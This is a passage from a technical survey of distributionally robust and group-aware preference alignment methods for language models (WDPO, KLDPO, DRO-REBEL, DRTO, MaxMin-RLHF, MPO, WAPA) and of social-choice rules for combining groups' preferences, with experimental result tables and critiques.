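For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the fitted parameters that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. The bound for ordinary DPO shrinks with the square root, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The proof assumes that every distribution in the ambiguity set covers all directions of the feature space. A set large enough to include distributions concentrated on a few similar comparisons violates this assumption, so the guarantee applies only when the set's radius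 is small.

Their first experiment trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences between texts. The reward combined two scores from an emotion classifier, weighted 10% on anger and 90% on fear. DPO's performance fell sharply as the evaluation reward put more weight on anger, while both robust methods stayed fairly stable.

A second experiment used ArmoRM, an automatic reward model with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and coherence. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of these scores and evaluated it on five scores, including three not used in its training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. However, they trained every model for four epochs, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage, since it had done best after two in a related experiment.

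The last experiment used ArmoRM's overall score to pick the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt, then tested the trained models on six general benchmarks. The table shows results for three of these benchmarks and the average of all six.

| Llama model and method | Following instructions (%) | Mathematics (%) | Multistep reasoning (%) | Average of six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (two epochs) | 48 | 8 | 35 | 28 |
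| 1B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.05$) | 56 | 8 | 32 | 29 |
| 1B, WDPO ($\rho_0 = 0.01$) | 52 | 9 | 34 | 29 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 33 |
| 3B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.005$) | 74 | 19 | 35 | 39 |
| 3B, WDPO ($\rho_0 = 0.005$) | 62 | 6 | 36 | 34 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 37 |
| 8B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.01$) | 75 | 22 | 36 | 42 |

KLDPO substantially improves the larger models' scores, but these benchmarks measure ability rather than agreement with preferences. After ordinary DPO, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics than the 1B model, which suggests that DPO had damaged the larger model. KLDPO's gains may therefore come mainly from doing less damage.

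### Online alignment by regression

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, instead build on REBEL, an algorithm in which the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two new answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The next policy minimizes the squared error

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

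If the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, the update should multiply the first answer's odds against the second by $e^1 \approx 2.7$.

DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst case of this error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set. As in WDPO and KLDPO, the Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty and the KL version reweights the data. The chi-squared version, which measures distance as the average squared relative change in the weights, finds its weights by solving a one-variable problem.

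Sahu and Wells prove that the parameter error can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as in ordinary RLHF under favourable conditions. They also prove this rate for WDPO and KLDPO, which Xu and colleagues had left as an open question. Squared error also improves the constants in the bounds, because it has the same curvature everywhere, whereas DPO's logistic loss is nearly flat where the policy is already confident, so the data only weakly constrain the parameters there.

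DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods on the emotion and ArmoRM tests of Xu and colleagues, and on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that it had not trained on. Its gains over WDPO or KLDPO could come from its use of regression and fresh answers, though, so measuring the effect of the worst-case objective requires a comparison with plain REBEL.

### Reweighting parts of an answer

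In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) take the worst case over parts of answers. Their method, DRTO, builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that rewards each token according to how much a DPO-trained model favours it over the reference policy. DRTO splits each answer into spans at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, which often mark a new step in the reasoning. It allows at most eight spans per answer, each at least 16 tokens long, and computes each span's average PPO loss $L_s$.

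At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is the negative of its advantage. A high-loss span is therefore one that turned out worse than expected, and DRTO makes the model learn more from these spans than from those that turned out better than expected.

The KL version fixes the radius at 0.01 and works out the matching temperature for each minibatch. The chi-squared version uses a radius of 0.1 and minimizes

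$$\text{mean}(L_s) + \sqrt{\rho}\;\text{sd}(L_s).$$

The chi-squared and KL versions both adjust the weights only modestly. A span whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets 1.6 times its usual weight in the chi-squared version and, if losses are roughly normally distributed, 1.3 times in the KL version.

The mathematics experiments trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 problems from OpenMathInstruct.

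| Test (accuracy, %) | RTO | DAPO | KL-DRTO | Chi-squared DRTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 73.2 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 74.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 18.0 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

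If DRTO worked by protecting against shift, it should have helped most where the test differed most from the training data. The chi-squared version gained 5.5 points on ordinary GSM8K, which Jin and colleagues describe as closest to the training data, but only 0.8 in Spanish and 1.0 on GPQA. The GPQA percentages fit a test with 198 questions, so that gain is two questions. However, neither version beat RTO when the model trained on GSM8K itself, which fits a method that helps only under shift.

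Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write code. KL-DRTO scored 40.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, compared with 37.8% for RTO, but supervised fine-tuning also scored 40.5%. All results come from one training run per method. DRTO took about 16% longer to train than RTO.

Dividing answers into spans seems to matter for the chi-squared version, which scored 3.8 points lower on MATH-500 when it reweighted whole answers. For the KL version, the difference was only 0.2 points.

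### Which shifts, and how large a radius

Xu and colleagues motivate their work with users whose preferences differ by region, demographic group and time. In their experiments, they changed the mixture of simulated rewards and then the task. Mandal and colleagues changed the prompts and tasks, and in some runs removed a training source. The annotators behind their training and test sets surely differ too, but the results cannot show how much that mattered. Jin and colleagues changed the prompt format, language, difficulty and subject of problems, but the correct answer to an arithmetic problem is the same for every user. A gain on such tests does not show that a model would better serve people with other values.

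In principle, the radius should match the largest shift that developers expect. Suppose that a group supplies 10% of the training items. These are the largest shares it can have in the worst case:

| Ambiguity set | Largest share of the group |
|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 30% |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 19.5% |
| KL, radius 0.01 | 14.5% |

The same sets also include every other shift of that size, such as shifts towards the hardest or worst-labelled items. Optimising against them is therefore more conservative than optimising against a set that contains only mixtures of known groups.

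Mandal and colleagues compared radii from 0.1 to 1.0 on the test benchmarks. The best radius was 0.2 for the Gemma-2B reward model, 0.1 for PPO on the two chat tests, and 0.4 or 0.8 for DPO, depending on the test. A developer who has no data from the new population cannot choose a radius this way. Xu and colleagues report KLDPO temperatures ranging from 0.1 for the smallest model to 0.005 for the larger ones. Jin and colleagues used the same two radii for mathematics and code, so their gains are less likely to come from fitting the radius to each test.

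### Rare preferences and wrong labels

When comparisons split 80 to 20 between answers A and B, an ordinary reward model puts A ahead by 1.39, as in the earlier example. Under log loss, the robust model fits the most evenly split distribution in the ambiguity set. With a total variation radius of 0.1, A's share falls to 70% and its lead to 0.85. With a radius of 0.3, A has no lead. The robust fit is a sensible compromise if a fifth of the annotators prefer B and their share may grow, but it moves the model further from the truth if everyone prefers A and the labels favoring B are mistakes.

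Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) correct in the opposite direction, because they assume that annotators mistakenly flip labels with a known probability. If that probability is 10%, an observed share of 80% implies a true share of 87.5%, and A's lead should grow to 1.95. Since the two approaches reach opposite conclusions from the same data, choosing between them requires information about the annotators.

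In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed Dr. DPO, an earlier use of DRO for preference data that targets wrong labels. According to Sahu and Wells, it has a tunable parameter for the reliability of comparisons. Xu and colleagues object that its developers did not test it on shifts in preferences. Another method, R3M, treats wrong labels as sparse outliers. In pooled data, the preferences of a very small minority would look much like these outliers.

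The newer methods do not distinguish the two cases. Robust RLHF and KLDPO give more weight to a high-loss comparison whatever the reason for its loss, and only the radius or temperature limits the damage from a wrong label. WDPO applies a penalty that is largest, other things being equal, for comparisons that the policy ranks incorrectly, although it does not reweight comparisons directly. DRTO limits the harm by keeping its weights close to equal. DRO-REBEL trains the policy on a reward model's scores, so annotators' mistakes do not enter that training directly, but the reward model's errors do. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons has also already averaged out much of what a minority preferred.

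Wrong labels did serious harm when Mindermann and colleagues selected training images by raw loss, but the emotion experiment of Xu and colleagues suggests that preference training can tolerate a lot of noise. The rewards in that experiment lie between 0 and 1, so unless the researchers rescaled them, under the Bradley-Terry model the better answer is preferred at most 73% of the time, and at least 27% of the labels favour the worse one. The robust methods still held up better than DPO. But because they give weight to contrary labels, they may only have learned a weaker preference for fear, which would make their performance fall less when the evaluation moved towards anger. Stopping DPO earlier or using a stronger KL penalty might have had the same effect.

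Where rare preferences occur determines whether developers can distinguish them from random errors. If they concern unusual prompts and the labels are consistent, the model can learn them and their loss will fall, while the loss on random errors stays high. Excess loss over a good reference model could then distinguish the two. If a minority disagrees with the majority about common prompts, its comparisons look like errors however long training lasts. Developers would then need to know which comparisons came from the same person, since someone with a different view disagrees more consistently than someone who is careless.

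The main experiments by Mandal, Xu, Jin and their colleagues do not vary minority views and labeling mistakes separately. A direct test could make two versions of one set of comparisons. In the first, a tenth of the comparisons would come from people who consistently hold a minority view. In the second, a tenth of the majority's labels would be flipped at random. Training the robust and noise-correcting methods on both versions, and measuring accuracy separately for the majority and the minority, would show how well each method protects a real minority and how much accuracy it loses to labeling mistakes.

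## How worst-group alignment fares in later comparisons and on human data

In tests by other researchers, MaxMin-RLHF has not reliably served the worst-off group better than simpler methods, and its results are often poor when that group supplies few preference comparisons. These tests used simulated preferences or language models as judges. Two studies from 2026 use ratings by people, but neither has people rate a language model trained for the worst-off group.

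### MaxMin-RLHF against an equal blend

In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran MaxMin-RLHF with three goals (helpful, harmless and humorous answers) instead of groups of people. They compared it with Reward Soups, which combines three single-goal models with equal weights, and with their own method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO). Every policy started from Qwen 2.5-7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won, excluding ties.

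| KL penalty and method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$, Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| $\beta = 0.5$, Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| $\beta = 0.5$, MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
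| $\beta = 0.5$, MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

At both penalty settings, MaxMin-RLHF had a lower minimum win rate and a lower average than the equal blend. With the weaker penalty, its minimum was 44.6%, barely above the 44.4% of a model trained only to be humorous.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the max-min objective. The MaxMin-RLHF policy learned by reinforcement learning from three ready-made reward models, whereas the other methods combined policies trained with DPO. A poor reward model for helpfulness could explain the low score. The table also has no policy trained on the average of the same three rewards, which would show what taking the minimum adds. Wang and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF as unstable and computationally demanding, neither of which win rates measure. The computation required limited them to two values of $\beta$.

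MPO trains one policy $\pi_k$ for each goal and multiplies their probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ sum to 1, and MPO finds them by search, without training the policies further. Before taking the minimum, MPO rescales each reward so that any constant added to it cancels, which removes MaxMin-RLHF's problem of unknown zero points. The objective for goal $k$ then becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$, the negative of the alignment gap, so MPO minimizes the largest gap between a goal's own best policy and the shared one.

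For example, suppose one group's best policy picks answer A 90% of the time and another's picks it 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, MPO picks A 58% of the time, which gives both groups a gap of 0.35. In the earlier example with these two groups, the policy trained on pooled preferences had gaps of 0.08 for the majority and 0.73 for the minority.

Comparing MPO with Reward Soups gives better evidence about worst-case weights, because both combine single-goal policies. Across the two penalty settings, MPO's lowest win rate was 1.5 and 3.1 points higher than that of Reward Soups. Its average win rate was 2.3 points lower with the weaker penalty and 3.1 points higher with the stronger one. These differences are small, given that a single win rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 points with 400 prompts, the number Wang and colleagues used in another experiment.

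### When the worst-off group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the minority group's share of the comparisons to measure how much a shortage of data from that group harms MaxMin-RLHF.

In one task, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority wanted concise, positive ones. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved school mathematics problems. The majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted detailed, Socratic explanations, so the groups' preferences conflicted.

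Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the max-min objective but learns one set of features from all the comparisons and only a few weights for each group. The error bound for a group's reward then shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, rather than the number from that group. For a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons, this could make the bound ten times smaller, other things being equal.

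The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is for a policy trained with the true scores instead of learned rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
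| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, the minority group's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell steadily as the group shrank. Sharing features closed 34% to 44% of the gap to the policy trained with the true scores.

The mathematics results are less regular. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a minority of 1% than with one of 5% or 10%, and it beat SharedRep-RLHF at 15% and 20%. The reported margins of error, at most 0.004, are far too small to explain these swings, so they probably leave out variation between training runs. SharedRep-RLHF was also 5.6 and 8.9 points behind on the minority's win rate at the two largest shares, although Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as ahead on that measure.

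Formulas and automatic classifiers produced all these scores. The tables cover only the minority and include no ordinary RLHF policy, so they do not show whether the minority gained over pooled training or what the majority lost.

Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much data it takes to identify the worst-off group. Their proof equates this group with the one whose best policy has the highest entropy, which tends to be the group with the weakest preferences. This equivalence does not hold in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's entropy.

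Other work extends the max-min idea to several goals at once. In *Projection Optimization* (2025), each group has a target set of acceptable reward levels, and one choice of target closely matches MaxMin-RLHF. The policy can be trained either to reach the region that satisfies every group or to minimize a weighted sum of squared distances from the groups' targets. The second objective is less strict than max-min. With equal weights, it scores distances of 0 and 4 as better than distances of 3 and 3, although the worst-off group is further from its target. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, a 2025 decoding method by Son and colleagues also uses the max-min framework.

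*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) had earlier found that group DRO did better than ordinary PPO, a more favourable result for worst-group training. The paper attributes the improvement to the extra optimization for the worst group, but its main purpose was to promote a different method.

### Preferences of real people

PRISM, Community Alignment and DICES could all be used to test worst-group alignment on data from people with known backgrounds. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and their values, talked to language models, and rated the answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment as 233,000 comparisons in several languages from representative samples in five countries. DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by a demographically varied pool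 of raters.

PRISM's raters scored single answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Such scores could help with the problem of unknown zero points.

Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM. One learned from everyone's comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the other also learned a short numerical profile of each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 of the same participants talked to both models, to the original Llama, and to a version that received a written description of the participant. They did not know which model was which.

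| Model | Chosen as best first answer (%) | Rating compared with the original Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 22.0 | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7 | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Trained with individual profiles | 31.8 | +5.8 |

Pooled training raised ratings three quarters as much as using individual profiles did. This suggests that most people lose little when a model averages over a diverse population, in which case group weights could improve the average only slightly. However, some of the gain came from longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage more than the personalized model's.

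Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a single answer rarely had to serve people with opposed views on the same question. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have learned which answers suit the people who ask certain kinds of questions. If so, PRISM is only a mild test of conflict between groups.

The main results average over participants, so they cannot show whether the worst-off group gained. The 530 participants came from 52 countries, an average of about ten per country. With ten people and four conversations each, a choice rate near 30% would have a standard error of at least 7 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two trained models.

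PRISM also offers limited variety in its answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, tested whether four preference-learning algorithms could learn traditional, secular, survival-oriented and self-expressive values from PRISM. Standard methods struggled because the candidate answers were too similar. Group weights cannot fix this, since a comparison between two secular answers reveals little about someone who wanted a traditional one.

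Researchers have begun to use these datasets together. *MixDPO* (2026) uses PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to compare DPO with a variant that models the strength of preferences. The Anthropic data has no demographic labels, so it serves as a more homogeneous control.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. On average, the simulated users ranked the four models almost as people did, but they were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

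Small differences between methods were also unreliable. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it reversed the order of the pooled and personalized models. In its own conversations, it chose the model listed first in its prompt as best 45% of the time and the model listed last 7% of the time.

Simulated users in Kirk and colleagues' study raised a narrower range of topics and resembled each other more than real users did. A simulated group may therefore contain less disagreement than the people it represents, which makes it easier to identify and satisfy. This weakens the evidence for MaxMin-RLHF in particular, because GPT-4 played every annotator in its larger experiment. The study's simulator, GPT-4o with a written profile, is fairly simple, though, and newer ones may do better.

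### Groupwise guarantees on coffee ratings

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a group method called GLHF on human ratings of four coffees rather than of language model answers. GLHF takes a person's group memberships as input and can choose different coffees for different groups. They trained it on one simulated comparison per respondent and evaluated the result on held-out ratings.

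GLHF keeps a separate set of choice probabilities for each group and, for each person, combines the sets from all the groups they belong to. It tries to ensure that no group would, on average, prefer a single fixed set of probabilities to what its members receive. By contrast, group robust preference optimization protects only the group with the largest loss.

The measure was distortion, the average rating a group would get from its best fixed choice divided by the average rating it actually gets. Averaged over runs, the worst group's distortion was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, which gives everyone the same policy, chosen so that no alternative beats it on average. The worst group's best fixed choice would have raised its ratings by 8% and 28%, respectively. Distortion was lower with GLHF than with Nash learning in every group.

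Part of this gain must come from serving people differently, which Nash learning cannot do. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using group information than for any particular way of protecting the worst group. The theory also has the familiar weakness of a looser error bound for small groups. At large sample sizes, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people sampled from a group, so it is about five times wider for a group that makes up 1% of the sample than for one that makes up 25%.

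### Choosing whose preferences to collect

If poor reward data harms small groups, collecting better data may help more than reweighting existing data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who can buy human labels for only 20% of comparisons and uses a language model to predict the rest. Its method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), selects which labels to buy.

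For each comparison, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that a person prefers the first answer. Three other language models give their own estimates, with average $\hat\mu$. The expected squared error of the first model's guess is then

$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2 .$$

If the Qwen model says 0.9 and the others average 0.3, $s$ is 0.57. If they all say 0.9, it is 0.09. A person's utility $U_i$ is 1 minus the average error over all their comparisons, and a purchased label counts as having no error. At every step, WAPA buys the label with the largest gain in total welfare, which for a person with $M$ comparisons is approximately

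$$\frac{s}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}.$$

The weight $w_i$ lets a developer favour a chosen group. With $\rho = 1$, an improvement counts the same whoever receives it. Lower values of $\rho$ favour people whose preferences the labels represent poorly, and a sufficiently negative $\rho$ leads to a max-min allocation. With $\rho = -5$, a person with a utility of 0.77 gets 26% more weight than one with 0.82.

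Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on synthetic preferences of simulated personas, and used survey answers to test only the acquisition step. The target group was a random tenth of the personas, so its members had no particular preferences in common. The table gives the average utility, in percent, over the four main persona collections.

| Labels bought | All personas | Lowest 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
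| None | 81.6 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| 20%, at random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| 20%, WAPA with equal weights and $\rho = 1$ | 90.1 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| 20%, WAPA with double weight for the target and $\rho = -5$ | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93.9 |

Most of the benefit for the worst-represented personas came from finding incorrect guesses rather than from giving them more weight. WAPA with equal weights raised the lowest tenth by 5.4 points over random selection. Without a target group, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Favouring a target group raised its utility by about 4 points and lowered the overall average by less than 0.2.

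The error score has the same weakness as raw loss. It equals $(\hat p - \hat\mu)^2 + \hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)$, and the second term is large whenever a choice is hard to predict. If all the models predict 0.5, $s$ is 0.25, nearly three times its value when they all predict 0.9. Buying the label removes this error from the dataset by definition, but the policy learns little from one more nearly random choice. Using only the first term would direct the budget towards errors that better predictions could correct.

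Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the resulting mixtures of labels. On new comparisons, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using true labels throughout, and 72% to 105% of the improvement for the lowest tenth. BAL-PM, an existing method for selecting informative comparisons, recovered 50% to 59% of the average improvement. The ranges include personas that contributed no training data, which is a useful check, although the personas were simulated.

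The welfare settings mattered even less after training. They clearly changed who received labels but had little effect on how well the final model predicted their preferences. In two collections, changing the settings moved each utility measure by at most 0.13 points on personas from the training data, while WAPA's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37.

Ding and colleagues also asked 13 people to rank written answers without knowing which method produced them. With 1 as the best rank, WAPA averaged 2.30, training on all true labels 2.31, and random selection 2.75. But the raters judged whether an answer suited a described persona rather than whether they liked it themselves.

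None of these studies trains a language model on the preferences of some members of a group and then has other members rate its answers. PRISM-X comes closest, but its participants had supplied the training data. A direct test would hold out some people from every group, train policies with pooled, equal and worst-group weights, and have the held-out people compare the policies' answers blind. It would need enough raters in each group to measure differences of a few points, and prompts on which the groups are known to disagree.

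## Max-min against other rules for combining groups' preferences

Max-min is one of several rules for turning conflicting preferences into a single policy. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares these rules by their outcomes and by the information they need. Max-min protects small groups more strongly than the main alternatives do. But its outcome depends heavily on how developers divide people into groups, and a group can gain by appearing worse off than it is.

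### Three answers and three rules

Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another. Answer A gives the larger group a reward of 1 and the smaller group 0, answer B does the reverse, and answer C gives both 0.7. The example leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that rewards are comparable between groups, which fitting separate reward models does not ensure.

The utilitarian rule maximizes the average reward over all people. The egalitarian rule, max-min, maximizes the lowest group reward. The proportional rule gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who like it best.

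| Rule | Choice | Reward for the 90% | Reward for the 10% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Max-min | C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Proportional | A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The utilitarian rule would switch to C if the larger group's share fell below 70%. Max-min picks C whatever the group sizes. The proportional rule never picks C, because C is nobody's favourite.

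Max-min gives the worst-off group strict priority. If the policy had to choose a single answer, C, which is worth 0.7 to both groups, would also beat an answer worth 1 to the majority and 0.69 to the minority. A gain of 0.01 for a tenth of users would then outweigh a loss of 0.3 for everyone else. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends averaging instead, arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms. It also notes a gap in this argument, because the theorem concerns preferences over lotteries (such as a policy that answers at random), while the paper defines utility only for definite outcomes.

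Ordinary reward learning follows none of the three rules exactly. Like DPO, it ranks answers by Borda count, which is their average win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, assuming unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model. When the loss is minimized, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. If people in the example always choose the answer they prefer, A scores 0.9, C 0.5 and B 0.1, so A wins.

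Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. With two groups, this gives a 49% minority no more influence than a 1% minority.

### Protection, and what it costs

Max-min can be applied without knowing how common each group will be among users. C has an average reward of 0.7 for any mixture of the two groups. A's average is 0.9 at the expected shares, but it drops to 0.5 if the groups turn out to be equally large. In this example, max-min guards against that drop, but its average reward is 0.2 lower than A's if the expected shares are right. Max-min makes most sense when the annotators may not be representative of the users.

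Max-min can lower the average reward much more if one group gives every response a low reward. Suppose that 1% of users, previously counted in the smaller group, give A, B and C rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The max-min policy now picks B 73% of the time and A 27%. This raises the new group's reward from 0.1 to 0.27 and lowers the majority's from 0.7 to 0.27. The average reward across all users falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

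One reply is to blend the average with the worst case, as Ramesh and colleagues propose for preference losses. If the average reward and the lowest group reward get equal weight, the resulting policy picks A three quarters of the time and C one quarter. The average rises to 0.85, but both small groups get only 0.175, so they lose most of the protection that max-min gave them.

It works better here to minimize the largest loss any group takes relative to its own best answer. Under C, the new group loses only 0.2 and the other two lose 0.3 each, and this rule selects C again. MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a version of this idea. The rule still ignores group size, so a tiny group with strong and unusual preferences can determine the policy here too.

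How developers define the groups matters just as much. If they group users by region and each of two regions has the same 90 to 10 split, both regions have average rewards of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for C. Max-min then picks A, which gives the minority no reward. Using many overlapping groups, such as region, age and religion, reduces this risk. But training a separate policy for every combination of memberships could require up to $2^K$ policies for $K$ groups, or 64 for six groups, each with little data.

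### Gains from exaggeration

A group can gain under max-min by understating how much it likes a compromise. Suppose the minority reports a reward of 0.5 for C when the true value is 0.7. The policy then picks B one sixth of the time and C otherwise, which equalizes the reported rewards. The minority's true reward rises from 0.70 to 0.75, while the majority's falls to 0.58. Reporting a value just above 0.3 would raise the minority's reward to nearly 0.79. If the minority reports less than 0.3, the policy drops C and chooses between A and B with equal probability, which leaves the minority with 0.5.

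Because max-min ignores group size, the majority could do the same in favour of A. The other two rules are less vulnerable to false reports in this example. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the minority cannot raise C's average above 0.73, so the utilitarian rule still picks A. Under the proportional rule, a group that names a false favourite only moves its own share to an answer it likes less.

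Annotators submit comparisons, so they would have to exaggerate through their choices. To make C look worse, the minority could choose B over C more often, and C over A less often, than its true preferences would lead it to.

One response is to design the learning method so that annotators gain little from manipulating their comparisons. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof learner for annotators who manipulate noisy comparisons. One extreme report generally moves a median less than it moves an average. The 2026 paper also expresses utilitarian, strategyproof and harm-bounded alignment as optimization problems over the same set, so developers could in principle compare what they would give up under each rule.

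Developers can also test a finished system by searching for the most profitable false report. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this approach for auctions run by neural networks. The search may miss that report, so a system can seem safe in training and still fail against a participant who searches harder.

### Distortion: what comparisons can reveal about average welfare

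The utilitarian rule also has a problem, because comparisons show which answer people prefer more clearly than how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the two groups make up 60% and 40% of users. C now has the highest average reward, 0.7 compared with 0.6 for A. But if people always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, so pooled training picks A. The best achievable average reward is then 1.17 times the average that training achieves.

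Noisy choices contain information about the strength of preferences. Let a person with utility $u$ prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(b\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$, where a larger $b$ means more consistent choices. (The papers below call this parameter $\beta$, which here denotes the KL penalty.) At $b = 1$, the majority chooses A over C only 57% of the time, while the minority chooses C over A 67% of the time. C wins most of the pooled comparisons between the two and has the highest Borda score. At $b = 10$, A has the highest Borda score again.

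The Borda score also depends on which answers the annotators see. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate answers can change learned rewards, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. At $b = 10$, adding seven paraphrases of B would give C the highest reward instead of A, because C beats B slightly more often than A does.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from relying on comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio, over all populations, between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method obtains from unlimited comparisons. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and the choice model above, with the same $b$ for everyone. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

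$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

At $b = 5$, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average. This happens because the relationship between utility and choice is curved. Per unit of utility, a tiny difference shifts the balance of wins and losses 2.5 times as much as the full difference between 0 and 1, so many weak preferences can outweigh fewer strong ones.

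Nash learning reaches this lower bound, with or without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about $b$ and at most of order $b^2$. With a limit, Gölz and colleagues found populations where the distortion grows exponentially in $b$. If the two answers in a pair are sampled with correlation, the distortion has no upper bound.

A 2026 paper co-authored by Haghtalab gives a more favourable picture. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the reference policy produces. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, and for a representative range of KL penalties,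 the distortion is of order

$$b\,B,$$

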